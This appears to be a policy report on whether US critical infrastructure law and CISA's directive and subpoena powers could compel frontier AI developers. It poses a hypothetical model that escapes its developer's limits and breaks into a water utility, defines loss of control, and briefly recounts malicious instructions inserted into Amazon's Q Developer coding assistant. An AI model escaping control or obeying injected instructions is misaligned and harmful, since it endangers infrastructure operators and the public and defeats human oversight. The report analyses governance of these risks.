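# Critical infrastructure and cybersecurity authorities as tools for AI risk in the United States

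## Critical infrastructure law and what it means to compel a company

United States law uses the term "critical infrastructure" for systems that the country cannot safely lose, such as the power grid, pipelines, drinking water, banks, hospitals and data networks. Since the late 1990s, Congress and successive presidents have built up statutes, directives and agencies to protect these systems from attack and breakdown. Most of these predate frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. But some of the agencies can give orders to private companies, which makes them an obvious place to look for federal authority over dangerous AI.

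Suppose a developer's model breaks into a water utility's control system, either because a criminal asked it to or because it has escaped the developer's limits. Could any of these agencies order the developer to hand over its logs, repair the fault or switch the model off, or could they only ask the developer to do so?

An agency can compel a company only if it holds a compulsory power, meaning legal authority to demand information or conduct, backed by a penalty or a court. Without one, it must rely on voluntary instruments (pledges, guidelines, accords and frameworks), which a company may ignore without breaking the law. By design, American infrastructure protection consists mostly of voluntary instruments.

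### The 2001 definition

The standard definition of critical infrastructure comes from the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, public health or safety, or some combination of these. The definition is still law, and later statutes and presidential directives continue to use it.

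*Critical Infrastructure* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes this wording as asset-centric and consequence-oriented. A power station qualifies because losing it would cause serious harm. The main worry about a frontier model, however, is that a working model could disable someone else's system. On a plain reading, a model that could disable a regional grid is not critical infrastructure if losing the model would only inconvenience its subscribers.

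Executive branch documents use slightly broader language. CISA, the federal cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, keeps a list of 55 "national critical functions", which it defines by the harm that their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would cause. Dysfunction could plausibly cover a system that misbehaves while running. But CISA created the list to analyze risk, and a company has no legal duty just because its work is on it.

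The 2001 definition imposes no duties by itself either. An agency needs a further statute to give orders, and that statute will have its own conditions. For example, federal law lets the Secretary of Energy order operators of critical electric infrastructure to take emergency measures during a declared grid security emergency. This power is strong but limited to the electricity system, so if an AI model caused the emergency, the Secretary's orders would go to the utilities under attack, not to the model's developer.

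The label has not always meant much in practice, either. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began a national database of critical assets with 160 entries in 2003. After DHS asked states to nominate assets, the database grew to 77,069 entries by 2006, and the department's inspector general found that it included petting zoos and water parks as well as dams and nuclear plants. A narrower successor list had 1,404 assets in May 2021, but CISA and others told government auditors that the program's results were of little use.

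### Presidential policy from 1998 to the present

Congress defined critical infrastructure, but presidents set up most of the organization for protecting it. President Clinton's Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63) of 1998 aimed to eliminate significant vulnerabilities in the nation's infrastructure within five years, in partnership with its private owners. By December 2000, a commission chartered by Congress found the work incomplete and the new centers for sharing threat information "still embryonic". After 2001, the emphasis shifted to listing assets and guarding them against terrorists. President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21) of 2013 shifted the emphasis to resilience against "all hazards", which include storms and equipment failures as well as attacks.

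National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), the most recent document in this line, replaced PPD-21 on April 30, 2024. It kept the existing sectors and their lead agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), it added no new sector, although DHS had raised the possibility of adding space and the bioeconomy. The policy did shift toward compulsion. Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, wrote that voluntary approaches had "meaningfully mitigated risk over the past decade, but more must be done". He told agencies that already had regulatory authority to use it to set minimum security requirements. He also gave the lead agencies 270 days to identify the worst gaps in the government's capacity to require and enforce such measures, and to draft legislation that would fill them. That legislation would have to go through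 Congress, because a president cannot create authority over private companies by memorandum.

The standing of NSM-22 is now uncertain. In *Executive Order 14239*, Trump (2025) directed his national security adviser to review the government's critical infrastructure policies, including NSM-22, and recommend changes within 180 days. The March 18 order did not rescind the memorandum, and no public replacement seems to have followed. The order also called for a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days, but the White House's *2026 National Resilience Strategy* (2026) came out about a year late, in June 2026.

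The underlying sector structure has nonetheless remained in place. In September 2026, three lawyers still advised companies to work out whether they operate within one of the 16 sectors, in *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules* (Brown, Brown and White, 2026). CISA's October 2026 strategy still relies on the sector agencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026).

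### Sixteen sectors and the agencies that look after them

Presidential policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. Each has at least one sector risk management agency (SRMA), a federal agency that coordinates with the companies in that sector. NSM-22 assigns these agencies as follows.

| Agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security (DHS) | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
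| DHS with the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| DHS with the Department of Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Department of Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Department of Energy | Energy |
| Department of the Treasury | Financial services |
| Department of Agriculture with Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
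| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

AI has no critical infrastructure sector of its own, and whether frontier developers already fall under the information technology sector is disputed. Some official language suggests they do not. The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026) quotes a December 2, 2026 statement in which the government said it was bringing together developers of "super intelligence", its current term for AI, with cloud and chip companies "and our critical infrastructure providers". This wording lists developers separately from infrastructure providers, though a press statement does not settle the legal question.

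An SRMA provides its sector with expertise, threat information and a regular point of contact in Washington. Congress has written those duties into statute, but the role carries no power to regulate. Some of the agencies in the table do regulate companies in their sectors, under separate laws that Congress passed for other reasons. The table therefore doesn't show which agencies can compel companies in their sectors to act.

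The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created within DHS in 2018, coordinates this arrangement. It mostly offers private owners free help, such as vulnerability scans, assessments and visits from regional advisers, though Congress has also given it a few narrow legal powers. According to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026), lawmakers heard at a November 2026 hearing that CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, and within a week the White House announced plans to hire more than 400. Earlier that month, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the administration's new AI group did not include CISA. Experts told him that without the agency, the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

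### Why the system rests on partnership

Companies, states and cities own most of the infrastructure the federal government wants to protect. They know their equipment far better than federal officials could, they pay for improvements, and they are usually first to learn of a break-in. From PDD-63 onward, policymakers concluded that they would get more from willing owners than from reluctant ones, so they left owners with final responsibility for their own assets, while the government supplied information, incentives and a place to talk. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross expressed the same view in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Cairncross Highlights Next Steps for National Cyber Strategy*. He described critical infrastructure as "defended by the private sector" and said that the effort will fail unless government and the private sector work together.

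The weakness of partnership is that a company weighs its own losses, while the public may bear much larger ones. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a fire at a small natural gas pumping station in rural Michigan in January 2019, on the coldest day of the year. The governor had to plead with residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the whole gas distribution system from collapsing, and automakers temporarily shut down production. The fire was not an attack, and the utility's own investigation found that it had maintained the equipment properly and that high winds had made a routine venting procedure dangerous.

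Both parts of this argument apply to frontier AI. Developers understand their models better than any agency does, so their cooperation is very valuable. But if a model does serious damage, most of it may well affect people who never dealt with the developer.

Partnership also requires a setting where companies can speak candidly. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a body within DHS, let officials and companies discuss weaknesses without the open-meeting rules that normally govern federal advisory committees. DHS ended the council on March 13, 2025. According to press reports in early 2026, the department was finishing plans for a replacement.

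### From advice to penalties

Between a friendly suggestion and a fine lie several kinds of government instrument. In rough order of force, with an example of each from outside AI:

1. Advice: in March 2020 CISA published guidelines on which workers were essential during the COVID-19 pandemic.
2. Information demand: CISA may subpoena an internet provider to learn which customer is running a vulnerable industrial system.
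3. Incident reporting: under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), many larger infrastructure companies will have to report serious cyber incidents to CISA once its rule takes effect.
4. Security requirement: until July 2023, high-risk chemical facilities had to meet federal standards against terrorism.
5. Inspection: CISA's chemical security inspectors checked that those facilities complied.
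6. Stop order: in 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after it learned that control-room operators were sleeping on duty.
7. Penalty: the following year the commission fined the plant's operator $1.25 million.

Congress can grant these powers separately. It may let an agency demand reports without giving it the power to act on what they contain. Advice can also become binding when another authority adopts it. CISA called its pandemic guidelines advisory, but some states gave them legal force by writing them into their own rules on workplace closures. The chemical program went from mandatory to voluntary when its legal authority lapsed in 2023. CISA's inspectors remained available to help the same plants with security, but the plants were free to decline.

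### Three kinds of AI risk, and loss of control

In April 2024 DHS published guidelines on AI for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. They are advice, the mildest instrument on the list, but their division of the subject is useful. The guidelines separate three kinds of risk:

- attacks using AI, as when a criminal has a model write malicious software to use against a pipeline company;
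- attacks on AI systems, as when an intruder tampers with the software that a utility uses to predict demand;
- failures in AI design or implementation, as when an automated controller cuts off power because its makers never prepared it for an unusual heat wave.

Loss of control of a model is harder to classify. It means, roughly, that an AI system acts outside what its developer authorized and the developer cannot promptly stop or correct it. Its cause makes it a failure of design, since no outsider need have done anything wrong, but its effects may look exactly like those of an attack using AI. The victim finds an intruder in its network and cannot tell whether a person sent it.

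Design failure is probably the better category for a model that escapes from a developer's internal test, but it fits poorly. DHS wrote the guidelines for companies that run infrastructure and use AI in it, and no such company is operating the model in this case. The choice of category also affects which laws apply. Powers that deal with attacks tend to place duties on the victim, such as reporting the intrusion or hardening its systems, but preventing a design failure requires authority over the company that built the model.

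Recent policy may widen the gap. NSM-22 used the phrase "all threats, all hazards", which expressly covered industrial accidents as well as sabotage. Trump's 2025 order called for a shift away from the all-hazards approach and for a national register of "natural and malign risks". A malfunctioning model is not obviously natural or malign. In its October 2026 strategy, CISA also promises to "deprioritize threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026). But the same passage commits CISA to analysis based on consequences, and an official applying that approach could rank an uncontrolled model very high.

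### Five questions to put to any authority

How much an infrastructure authority could do about a frontier AI developer depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Whom does it reach? A power over utilities or federal agencies may leave the company that built the model untouched.
2. What can the agency order? A duty to report an incident within days is a long way from a duty to shut a system down.
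3. How fast can the agency act? An emergency order can take effect at once, whereas Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022 and companies were still waiting for the final rule in September 2026.
4. What is the penalty for refusing? A fine that worries a small water company could be a rounding error for a large AI developer.
5. Against which kind of AI risk does the power work? An agency may have ample authority over a criminal's attack on a pipeline and none over a model that goes wrong inside the laboratory that made it.

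## Whether frontier AI developers already belong to a critical infrastructure sector

Frontier AI developers could belong to a critical infrastructure sector even though no sector has AI in its name. Software companies, for example, sit on the information technology sector's council, although there is no software sector. A developer might belong because something it owns meets the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure, or because its work matches the functions of an existing sector. If neither applies, the president could create a new sector.

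### What the 2001 definition covers at an AI company

The 2001 definition depends on what would happen if a system or asset stopped working or no longer existed. An AI company relies on several kinds of assets, and some fit the definition much better than others.

A trained model can qualify as critical infrastructure in principle, because Congress included virtual assets in the definition. In practice, whether it qualifies depends on who relies on it. Losing an unreleased model would be expensive for its developer but would affect almost nobody else. Such a model is therefore unlikely to qualify, which is awkward because it may be the most capable and least tested model in existence. Even a released model is rarely vital to the country, because customers who lose access to it can often switch to a competitor's.

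Hosted AI services have a stronger claim to belong to a sector. The model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, and customers use it over the internet and build their work around it. *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the most detailed case that customers rely on AI this way. It cites a 2024 survey in which 64 percent of federal employees used AI applications daily or several times a week, and a 2025 survey in which 51 percent of professional software developers used AI tools every day. The Pentagon has also made Palantir's Maven Smart System a formal program and intends to build it into military command and control.

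The survey figures measure use, but the definition is about dependence. An official who loses a drafting assistant for a day can write the memo herself. Some of the report's other examples, such as the fraud detection that banks have run for over a decade, are older than frontier models. A hospital that could not treat patients during an AI outage would be a much stronger case. Even then, officials might prefer to reduce the dependence. The Congressional Research Service describes a broad shift in infrastructure policy toward making any single component less critical, which a hospital could do for its AI service by keeping a good manual backup.

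Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who holds a copy can run the model. The main worry is theft rather than destruction, since a developer presumably keeps more than one copy. Theft by copying does not meet the statute's test of "incapacity or destruction", because the original weights keep working. One could still argue that the weights of a model able to attack a power grid are vital to protect, which is a sensible reason for guarding them but does not satisfy the test.

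Data centers fit the definition of critical infrastructure most easily. They are physical, expensive and slow to replace, and they often run services other than AI. In March 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, which suggests that at least one government already considers them worthwhile targets. Data centers can also cause damage by malfunctioning. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that if large AI facilities disconnect unexpectedly during a grid disturbance, the sudden drop in demand can destabilize a regional power system.

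The definition of critical infrastructure fits data centers best and model weights worst, which is nearly the reverse of what someone worried about dangerous models would want. An agency that protects a data center gains no authority over the models inside it, and the developer may not own the data center.

### The functions of the information technology sector

Meeting the definition is only one way for a developer to belong to the sector. The information technology sector is unusual in that its members describe it by what they do, because so much of what they protect is virtual. CISA's *Information Technology Sector-Specific Plan* (2016), which a council of companies and a council of officials wrote together, has the fullest description. It lists six critical functions, and on an ordinary reading a frontier developer performs at least two of them.

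| Function in the 2016 plan | Does a frontier AI developer perform it? |
|---|---|
| Provide IT products and services | Yes |
| Provide incident management capabilities | Arguably, if defenders use its models to investigate and repair break-ins |
| Provide domain name resolution (turning web names into network addresses) | No |
| Provide identity management and related trust services | Mostly for its own users only |
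| Provide internet-based content, information and communications services | Yes, through chatbots and hosted models |
| Provide internet routing, access and connection | No |

Other parts of the plan support including AI developers in the sector. The plan counts research and development among the processes that make up these functions, so a company does not fall outside the sector just because its product is still in development. It also lists software companies among the members of the industry council.

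The plan describes the functions on its list as those "required to maintain or reconstitute networks" and their associated services. The internet would keep running if every chatbot went offline, so on a strict reading most of what a frontier developer sells is not critical to the sector, even though it is information technology. On a looser reading, a hosted model is one of the "associated services", and the developer belongs to the sector.

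The plan is also old. It was meant to guide the sector for four years, and its list of technology trends includes smartphones, cloud computing and "Big Data" but not AI. A later CISA fact sheet, *Introduction to the Information Technology Sector Risk Management Agency*, increases the number of critical functions to eight but does not list them. It keeps the same language about maintaining networks.

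The risks in the 2016 plan come from an assessment that the sector made in 2009. For IT products, the main worry is that someone deliberately corrupts the supply chain. For online content services, it is an accident that cripples electronic commerce, though the sector rated the likelihood of this as negligible. Neither risk resembles a loss of control, such as a product breaking into other companies' systems on its own.

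On balance, the looser reading seems better. The sector already includes software companies, e-mail providers and security vendors, and there is no obvious reason to exclude a company that sells AI models. Some developers belong on other grounds. Google, for example, would be in the sector for its cloud, e-mail and network businesses even if it had never trained a model. The harder cases are companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main business is AI models.

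The government's statement of December 2, 2026 listed AI developers separately from "our critical infrastructure providers", which is only weak evidence against this reading. According to The Blaze, the statement grouped the developers with cloud providers, which fit the 2016 plan about as well as any company could. It also named technology among the vital industries that are particularly vulnerable.

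Nobody has settled whether frontier AI developers belong to a sector, because for most purposes nobody has needed to. The industry council organizes and governs itself. In its review of the whole system, the Department of Homeland Security (2021) found that companies typically join such structures by nominating themselves or showing an interest. An AI company can ask to attend, and if it stays away, it loses some contacts and information but breaks no law.

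### Lists of the most important companies

Some companies matter far more than others in the same sector, so the government has also tried to identify the most important ones individually. The best-known list comes from section 9 of *Executive Order 13636* (2013), in which President Obama told the Secretary of Homeland Security to identify critical infrastructure where a cyber incident "could reasonably result in catastrophic regional or national effects". The Secretary must update the list every year and confidentially tell each owner that it is on the list and why. An owner who disagrees can ask the Secretary to reconsider.

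This test suits frontier AI better than the 2001 definition in one respect. It covers what a cyber incident could lead to, and the theft of a model's weights could plausibly lead to a catastrophe even while the developer's own systems kept running. But the infrastructure must already be critical, and under the order the Secretary "shall not identify any commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services".

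A model that a developer licenses to businesses looks much like a commercial IT product, and a chatbot subscription looks like a consumer IT service. But the exception's text does not mention IT services for businesses, so a hosted model that only banks or hospitals use might still qualify for the list. The text also does not mention facilities, so a data center could be listed. It is unclear whether the exception covers weights that a developer never sells, because they are arguably not a product. The department does not publish the list, so outsiders cannot check how it has resolved these questions.

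The order gives listed companies priority when the government processes security clearances for infrastructure staff. The lead agencies must report to the president each year on how far these companies take part in a voluntary cybersecurity program. Agencies that already regulated infrastructure had to consider the list when they judged whether their existing rules were strong enough. The order does not give the Secretary power to compel a listed company to do anything.

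Biden's 2024 memorandum, NSM-22, uses a newer category, "systemically important entities". These organizations control infrastructure whose disruption or malfunction could cause nationally significant harm that spreads from one system to the next. The word "malfunction" could make the category useful for addressing AI risk, because it covers a model that misbehaves while still running. But the category's purpose is again to decide which organizations get federal help first.

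In its 2021 review, the Department of Homeland Security recommended studying whether the Secretary needed new authority to designate high-priority infrastructure and "require certain actions from owners and operators". Congress would have to grant that compulsory power. One bill, the *Defense of United States Infrastructure Act of 2021*, covered systemically important infrastructure among other subjects. NSM-22 adopted a similar name in 2024 but did not include the power to compel owners and operators.

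### CISA's test for a new sector

If the existing sectors fit frontier AI developers badly, the president can add one. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2021 set out the procedure, which is now in the U.S. Code's *Sector Risk Management Agencies* section. At least once every five years, the Secretary of Homeland Security must evaluate the list of sectors and recommend any changes. The president then has 180 days to review a recommendation, revise the list "as appropriate" and explain the decision to Congress. The government must publish any designation in the Federal Register.

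The act also required DHS to explain how it would judge a proposed sector. CISA wrote the answer in an appendix to the 2021 review, in the form of five questions:

1. Does the proposed sector describe a logical collection of assets, systems or networks?
2. Does it provide a common function to the economy, government or society?
3. Could disruption have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety?
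4. Does it face risks that existing mechanisms, policies or governance structures do not fully address?
5. Do its main participants need to maintain a partnership beyond any they already have?

If officials and industry collectively answer yes to all five questions, CISA's process leads to a recommendation to designate. CISA describes the process as a deliberation that may produce several alternatives, and "not a fixed algorithm". So officials can still choose a simpler arrangement, such as widening an existing sector, even when a proposal scores well.

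Americans for Responsible Innovation condenses these questions into four and argues that AI meets all of them. It merges the first two into a requirement for a coherent sector, then asks whether disruption would be debilitating, whether there is a gap in governance, and whether coordination would help. Most of this is a fair paraphrase, but the last question is easier to satisfy than CISA's version, because almost any industry would benefit from more coordination. CISA asks whether an industry's members *need* a partnership beyond those they already have, and AI developers can already work through the information technology sector's council and its information-sharing center.

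Whether AI is a coherent sector depends on how one defines it. The report defines it to cover organizations, facilities and technologies whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI. It divides these into model development, computing facilities, chip design and manufacture, and the platforms that deliver AI to users. It also includes outside infrastructure built specifically for AI, such as on-site power plants at AI data centers and the communications lines between those centers.

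That grouping is logical in that every part contributes to a working AI service. But it spans the information technology, communications, energy and critical manufacturing sectors, and it would give a chip factory or a power plant a second sector agency. A sector of frontier developers alone would be tidier, but it would be very small and would leave out the data centers, which best fit the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure.

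The report is stronger on disruption. Its best argument is that a handful of companies build the models on which many other products run, so a flaw in one model can cause failures in many places at once. It gives the example of Amazon's coding assistant, Q Developer. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version, which had 964,000 installations, and the code failed to run only because the attacker had made a syntax error. Without that error, a single break-in could have reached a very large number of software projects.

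To show a governance gap, the report points to threats that ordinary cybersecurity rules were not designed for. Attackers can poison a model's training data, steal its weights, or "distill" it by training a copy on its answers to a large number of questions. These gaps are real, but nearly all of them involve attacks on AI systems, in which the developer is the victim. The report says far less about a model that escapes from its developer, and a sector built on its argument would mainly protect AI companies.

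### Why space and the bioeconomy did not become sectors

CISA has proposed new sectors before. In the 2021 review, DHS identified an opportunity to create sectors for space and for the bioeconomy, the part of the economy based on biological technology. In the White House's *Letter from the President to Select Congressional Leadership* (2022), Biden told Congress that he had reviewed the report and found no "critical concerns" with its findings or recommendations. He also said he intended to implement the recommendations, according to Nextgov's *CISA Highlights Space, Bioeconomy as Possible New Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2022). In 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that continues the work of a commission Congress set up, also supported a space sector.

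In April 2024, nearly two and a half years after the DHS report, Biden issued NSM-22 without adding a sector for space or the bioeconomy. Senior officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one did not "make sense", and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough to justify its own sector.

Americans for Responsible Innovation discusses these refusals and argues that AI is different. Its reply on the bioeconomy is persuasive. AI developers face some risks that no other industry does, such as someone stealing a trained model's weights or copying its abilities by asking it a long series of questions.

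The report's reply on space is weaker. It says that space already had regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission for satellite communications, whereas AI has no comparable authority. That may well be true, but the officials it quotes objected that space was spread across other sectors. The report spends several pages showing that AI is spread across government, defense, finance, energy and software, so much of its evidence that AI is vital also supports the objection that kept space from being designated a sector.

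However, the officials' reason applies equally to electricity, communications and information technology, which are part of every other sector and yet have sectors. Being used across sectors therefore cannot by itself disqualify AI. It matters more whether someone is watching the technology that the other sectors share. If one faulty model caused trouble at banks and hospitals on the same day, the Treasury would see the trouble at the banks and the Department of Health and Human Services would see the trouble at the hospitals. A lead agency for AI might be the first to notice that they had the same supplier.

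AI does not necessarily need a seventeenth sector. DHS said in 2021 that the United States already had well above the average number of sectors in a 2018 survey of other countries, and warned that having too many could fragment the work. The statute also lets the president designate subsectors. An AI subsector within information technology would give developers a clear place in the system without changing which sectors cover chip factories and power plants.

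### What officials have said

In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security for cyber infrastructure, said that frontier models would at the very least count as critical infrastructure one day, either through a new sector or through existing ones such as information technology and telecommunications. He noted that other industries, including space and cloud computing, had also asked for designation.

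Hayden predicted a turf war over who would lead. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the Americans for Responsible Innovation report, told Johnson that CISA made the most sense because it is already responsible for eight sectors and can coordinate across departments. But Johnson notes that the Commerce and Treasury departments have become more prominent under the Trump administration. CISA's depleted staff would also have to take on a demanding industry.

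DHS's criteria for choosing between candidate agencies are technical expertise, the sector's trust, and the resources to do the job. The 2021 review adds that an agency's regulatory authority is a central reason for giving it responsibility for a sector. By that standard, CISA is an odd choice because it has very little regulatory authority.

Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, considers AI a capability that comes from critical infrastructure, not critical infrastructure itself, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. "The things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical," he said, citing data centers and communications as examples.

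Andersen's distinction matches the 2001 definition, under which an AI company's data centers qualify as critical infrastructure but it is doubtful whether its models do. The distinction is less convincing as a general principle. Producing clean water also requires other infrastructure, including electricity and chemicals, and clean water is no less vital for that. Similarly, AI's dependence on data centers is little indication of how much everyone else depends on AI.

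Andersen also said CISA was moving away from treating whole industries as critical and toward focusing on their "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most harm. His examples included connections in the power grid, communications networks, transportation systems and health care databases. He argued that this would leave CISA with few enough systems to defend in practice.

If CISA follows through, the argument over an AI sector may matter less than whether particular AI systems make the list. A data center that serves hospitals in several states would be a strong candidate. A hosted model might qualify once enough essential services could not run without it. An unreleased model in a developer's laboratory would probably not, because Andersen's approach still starts from what the country would lose if a system failed. CISA would also need to make better lists than its predecessors,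 whose database once included petting zoos.

As of early December 2026, no president appears to have designated an AI sector. The next five-year evaluation of the sectors was due in November 2026, counting from the November 2021 report, but it seems to have produced no public recommendation on AI. Any designation must be published in the Federal Register, so it would be hard to miss.

### What designation would change

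Designation would benefit developers. Hayden told Johnson that it puts an industry in a special category, as part of something the population and the economy depend on. Johnson says designated industries receive, often for free, help with responding to incidents and staying in operation, cybersecurity software, current threat intelligence, and access to Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation, a federal program for monitoring networks. A lead agency would also give developers a say in which risks the government tackles first.

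A frontier developer can buy its own security software, so it needs free software far less than a small water utility does. It would probably gain most from intelligence about foreign spies who want its model weights, because no company can easily collect such intelligence itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore wants the intelligence agencies to assess the risks to AI and share what they can with industry.

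None of this creates a power to regulate. Under the statutory list of a lead agency's duties, which the Department of Homeland Security reproduces in full, the agency can at most recommend security measures. The list has no provision for ordering a company to adopt them or for fining one that refuses.

If the president had designated AI as a critical infrastructure sector before the developer's model broke into the water utility, the lead agency would know whom to call and might learn of the problem sooner. It could warn other utilities and ask the developer for its logs. But the designation alone would not let the agency compel the developer to hand over the logs or switch off the model.

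Supporters of designation largely accept that, under current law, it would not by itself create regulatory power. Americans for Responsible Innovation hopes that a lead agency would help create security standards, but it also asks Congress to empower the executive branch to set security baselines and to direct CISA to audit AI data centers and develop enforceable standards. The group also suggests that the agency could coordinate the use of laws such as the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president direct industrial production for national defense. Those laws apply with or without an AI sector. In an opinion column for SC Media, Travis Rosiek, an executive at the data-security company Rubrik, supported designation but warned against using it as a "regulatory hammer".

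Incident reporting is the one legal duty that might follow from designation. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects designation to bring AI companies under CIRCIA, the 2022 statute that would impose the duty. CIRCIA applies only to organizations in a critical infrastructure sector, and CISA's final rule will decide which of them must report. A developer that already belongs to the information technology sector might have to report even without designation.

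## What CISA can order: directives, subpoenas and the lapsed chemical security program

Belonging to a critical infrastructure sector would not let CISA give a frontier developer orders. Congress wrote each of CISA's compulsory powers for a specific problem other than AI. The agency can direct other federal agencies to secure their networks, and it can subpoena an internet provider to find out who owns a vulnerable machine. Until July 2023, it could also inspect, fine and close private chemical plants.

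### Directives to federal agencies

A binding operational directive is an order to federal agencies about the security of their own information systems. FISMA, the law on federal information security, authorizes these directives. The Secretary of Homeland Security develops them, and CISA issues them on the Secretary's behalf. The directives must follow the security policies of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management. OMB's director can revise or repeal any that don't.

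Within those limits, the Secretary has broad power to order agencies to report incidents, fix urgent weaknesses or meet "other operational requirements". The Secretary does not have to warn a private company first, even when the directive will take away its federal customers, as the 2017 order to remove Kaspersky's antivirus software did.

CISA's directives do not apply to national security systems, which include those for intelligence, military command and weapons. Other Defense Department and intelligence systems are also exempt if a breach would seriously damage the agency's mission. These exemptions presumably cover the Pentagon's Maven Smart System and many of the government's other sensitive uses of AI.

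When a known or reasonably suspected threat puts an agency's information at substantial risk, the Secretary can act faster by issuing an emergency directive, which orders the head of the agency to take "any lawful action" in operating the affected system. The directive must state its reasons and duration and use the least intrusive means that will work. If a directive would be too slow, the Secretary can personally authorize the use of the department's own tools for detecting and blocking intruders, and must notify Congress within seven days.

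"Any lawful action" can include ordering agencies to disconnect a product. CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives* page lists an order of January 31, 2024 about the software company Ivanti's remote-access products, which attackers were exploiting. Agencies had about two days to disconnect them. CISA could plausibly order agencies to disconnect a hosted AI model that was misbehaving on federal networks.

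The model would stay online for everyone else, though. An emergency directive can cover a system that a contractor runs for an agency, but only the portion that serves the agency, and the order still goes to the agency. For example, after Russian state hackers broke into Microsoft's corporate email and read messages the company had exchanged with federal agencies, CISA's directive of April 2, 2024 required the agencies, not Microsoft, to work out what the hackers had learned and replace any exposed passwords. In 2026, Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told AFCEA, an association for military communications and technology professionals, "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch."

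### BOD 26-04 and its deadlines

On June 10, 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, eight days after President Trump signed the executive order on frontier models that called for it. The directive is about fixing software flaws in general, although Federal News Network had reported that agencies could expect one on securing large language models. AI was part of the reason for the directive, because attackers can use AI to exploit a flaw sooner after the software's maker releases a patch.

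CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) ranks flaws by four questions:

- Can someone reach the affected machine from the public internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a list of flaws that attackers have already used?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

An agency has three days to fix a flaw that scores worst on all four. It must also check whether anyone broke in before the repair, since a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Some low-risk flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade. According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, CISA analyzed one large agency and found that 1 percent of its flaws would fall in the three-day group and 60 percent could wait.

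Agencies had to start updating their policies immediately and had 60 days to revise their processes for ongoing repairs. The repair deadlines apply from December 7, 2026, 180 days after the directive. The directive also revoked two older ones, including the 2021 directive that created the catalog, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*.

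A client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". They are far from normal practice. CyberScoop cites a Verizon report that in 2025 organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalog, and that a full fix took a median of 43 days. But if the figures from the one large agency are typical, the three-day rule will apply to few flaws, and agencies can put off a lot of other work to meet it.

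The lawyers' more important criticism is that the directive does not cover flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers exploit before CISA adds them to the catalog. It would therefore not cover a new flaw that a frontier model discovers and exploits the same day. The directive should help against attackers who use AI to exploit known flaws quickly, which is probably the more common problem, but it places no duty on the company whose model they use.

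Contractors are not bound either, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that run federal systems, so some vendors may face the same deadlines through their contracts.

### What happens when an agency ignores a directive

Usually very little happens when an agency fails to comply with a directive. In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general published an audit of an earlier directive, BOD 25-01, which CISA (2024) issued in December 2024 to make agencies secure their cloud services. Agencies had to list their cloud tenants (their separate accounts with a cloud provider), install tools to check them, and adopt a set of secure settings. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) and ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Says CISA Cannot Enforce SCuBA Requirements* report how many of the 102 civilian agencies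 fell short.

| Requirement | Deadline | Agencies that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a complete list of cloud tenants | February 21, 2025 | 40 |
| Install the assessment tools | April 25, 2025 | 53 |
| Adopt all the mandatory settings | June 20, 2025 | 88 |

In February 2026, eight months after the last deadline, 78 agencies still had not adopted all the settings. These figures somewhat overstate noncompliance, because an agency that missed one setting counts the same as one that ignored them all. But the missing settings included basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

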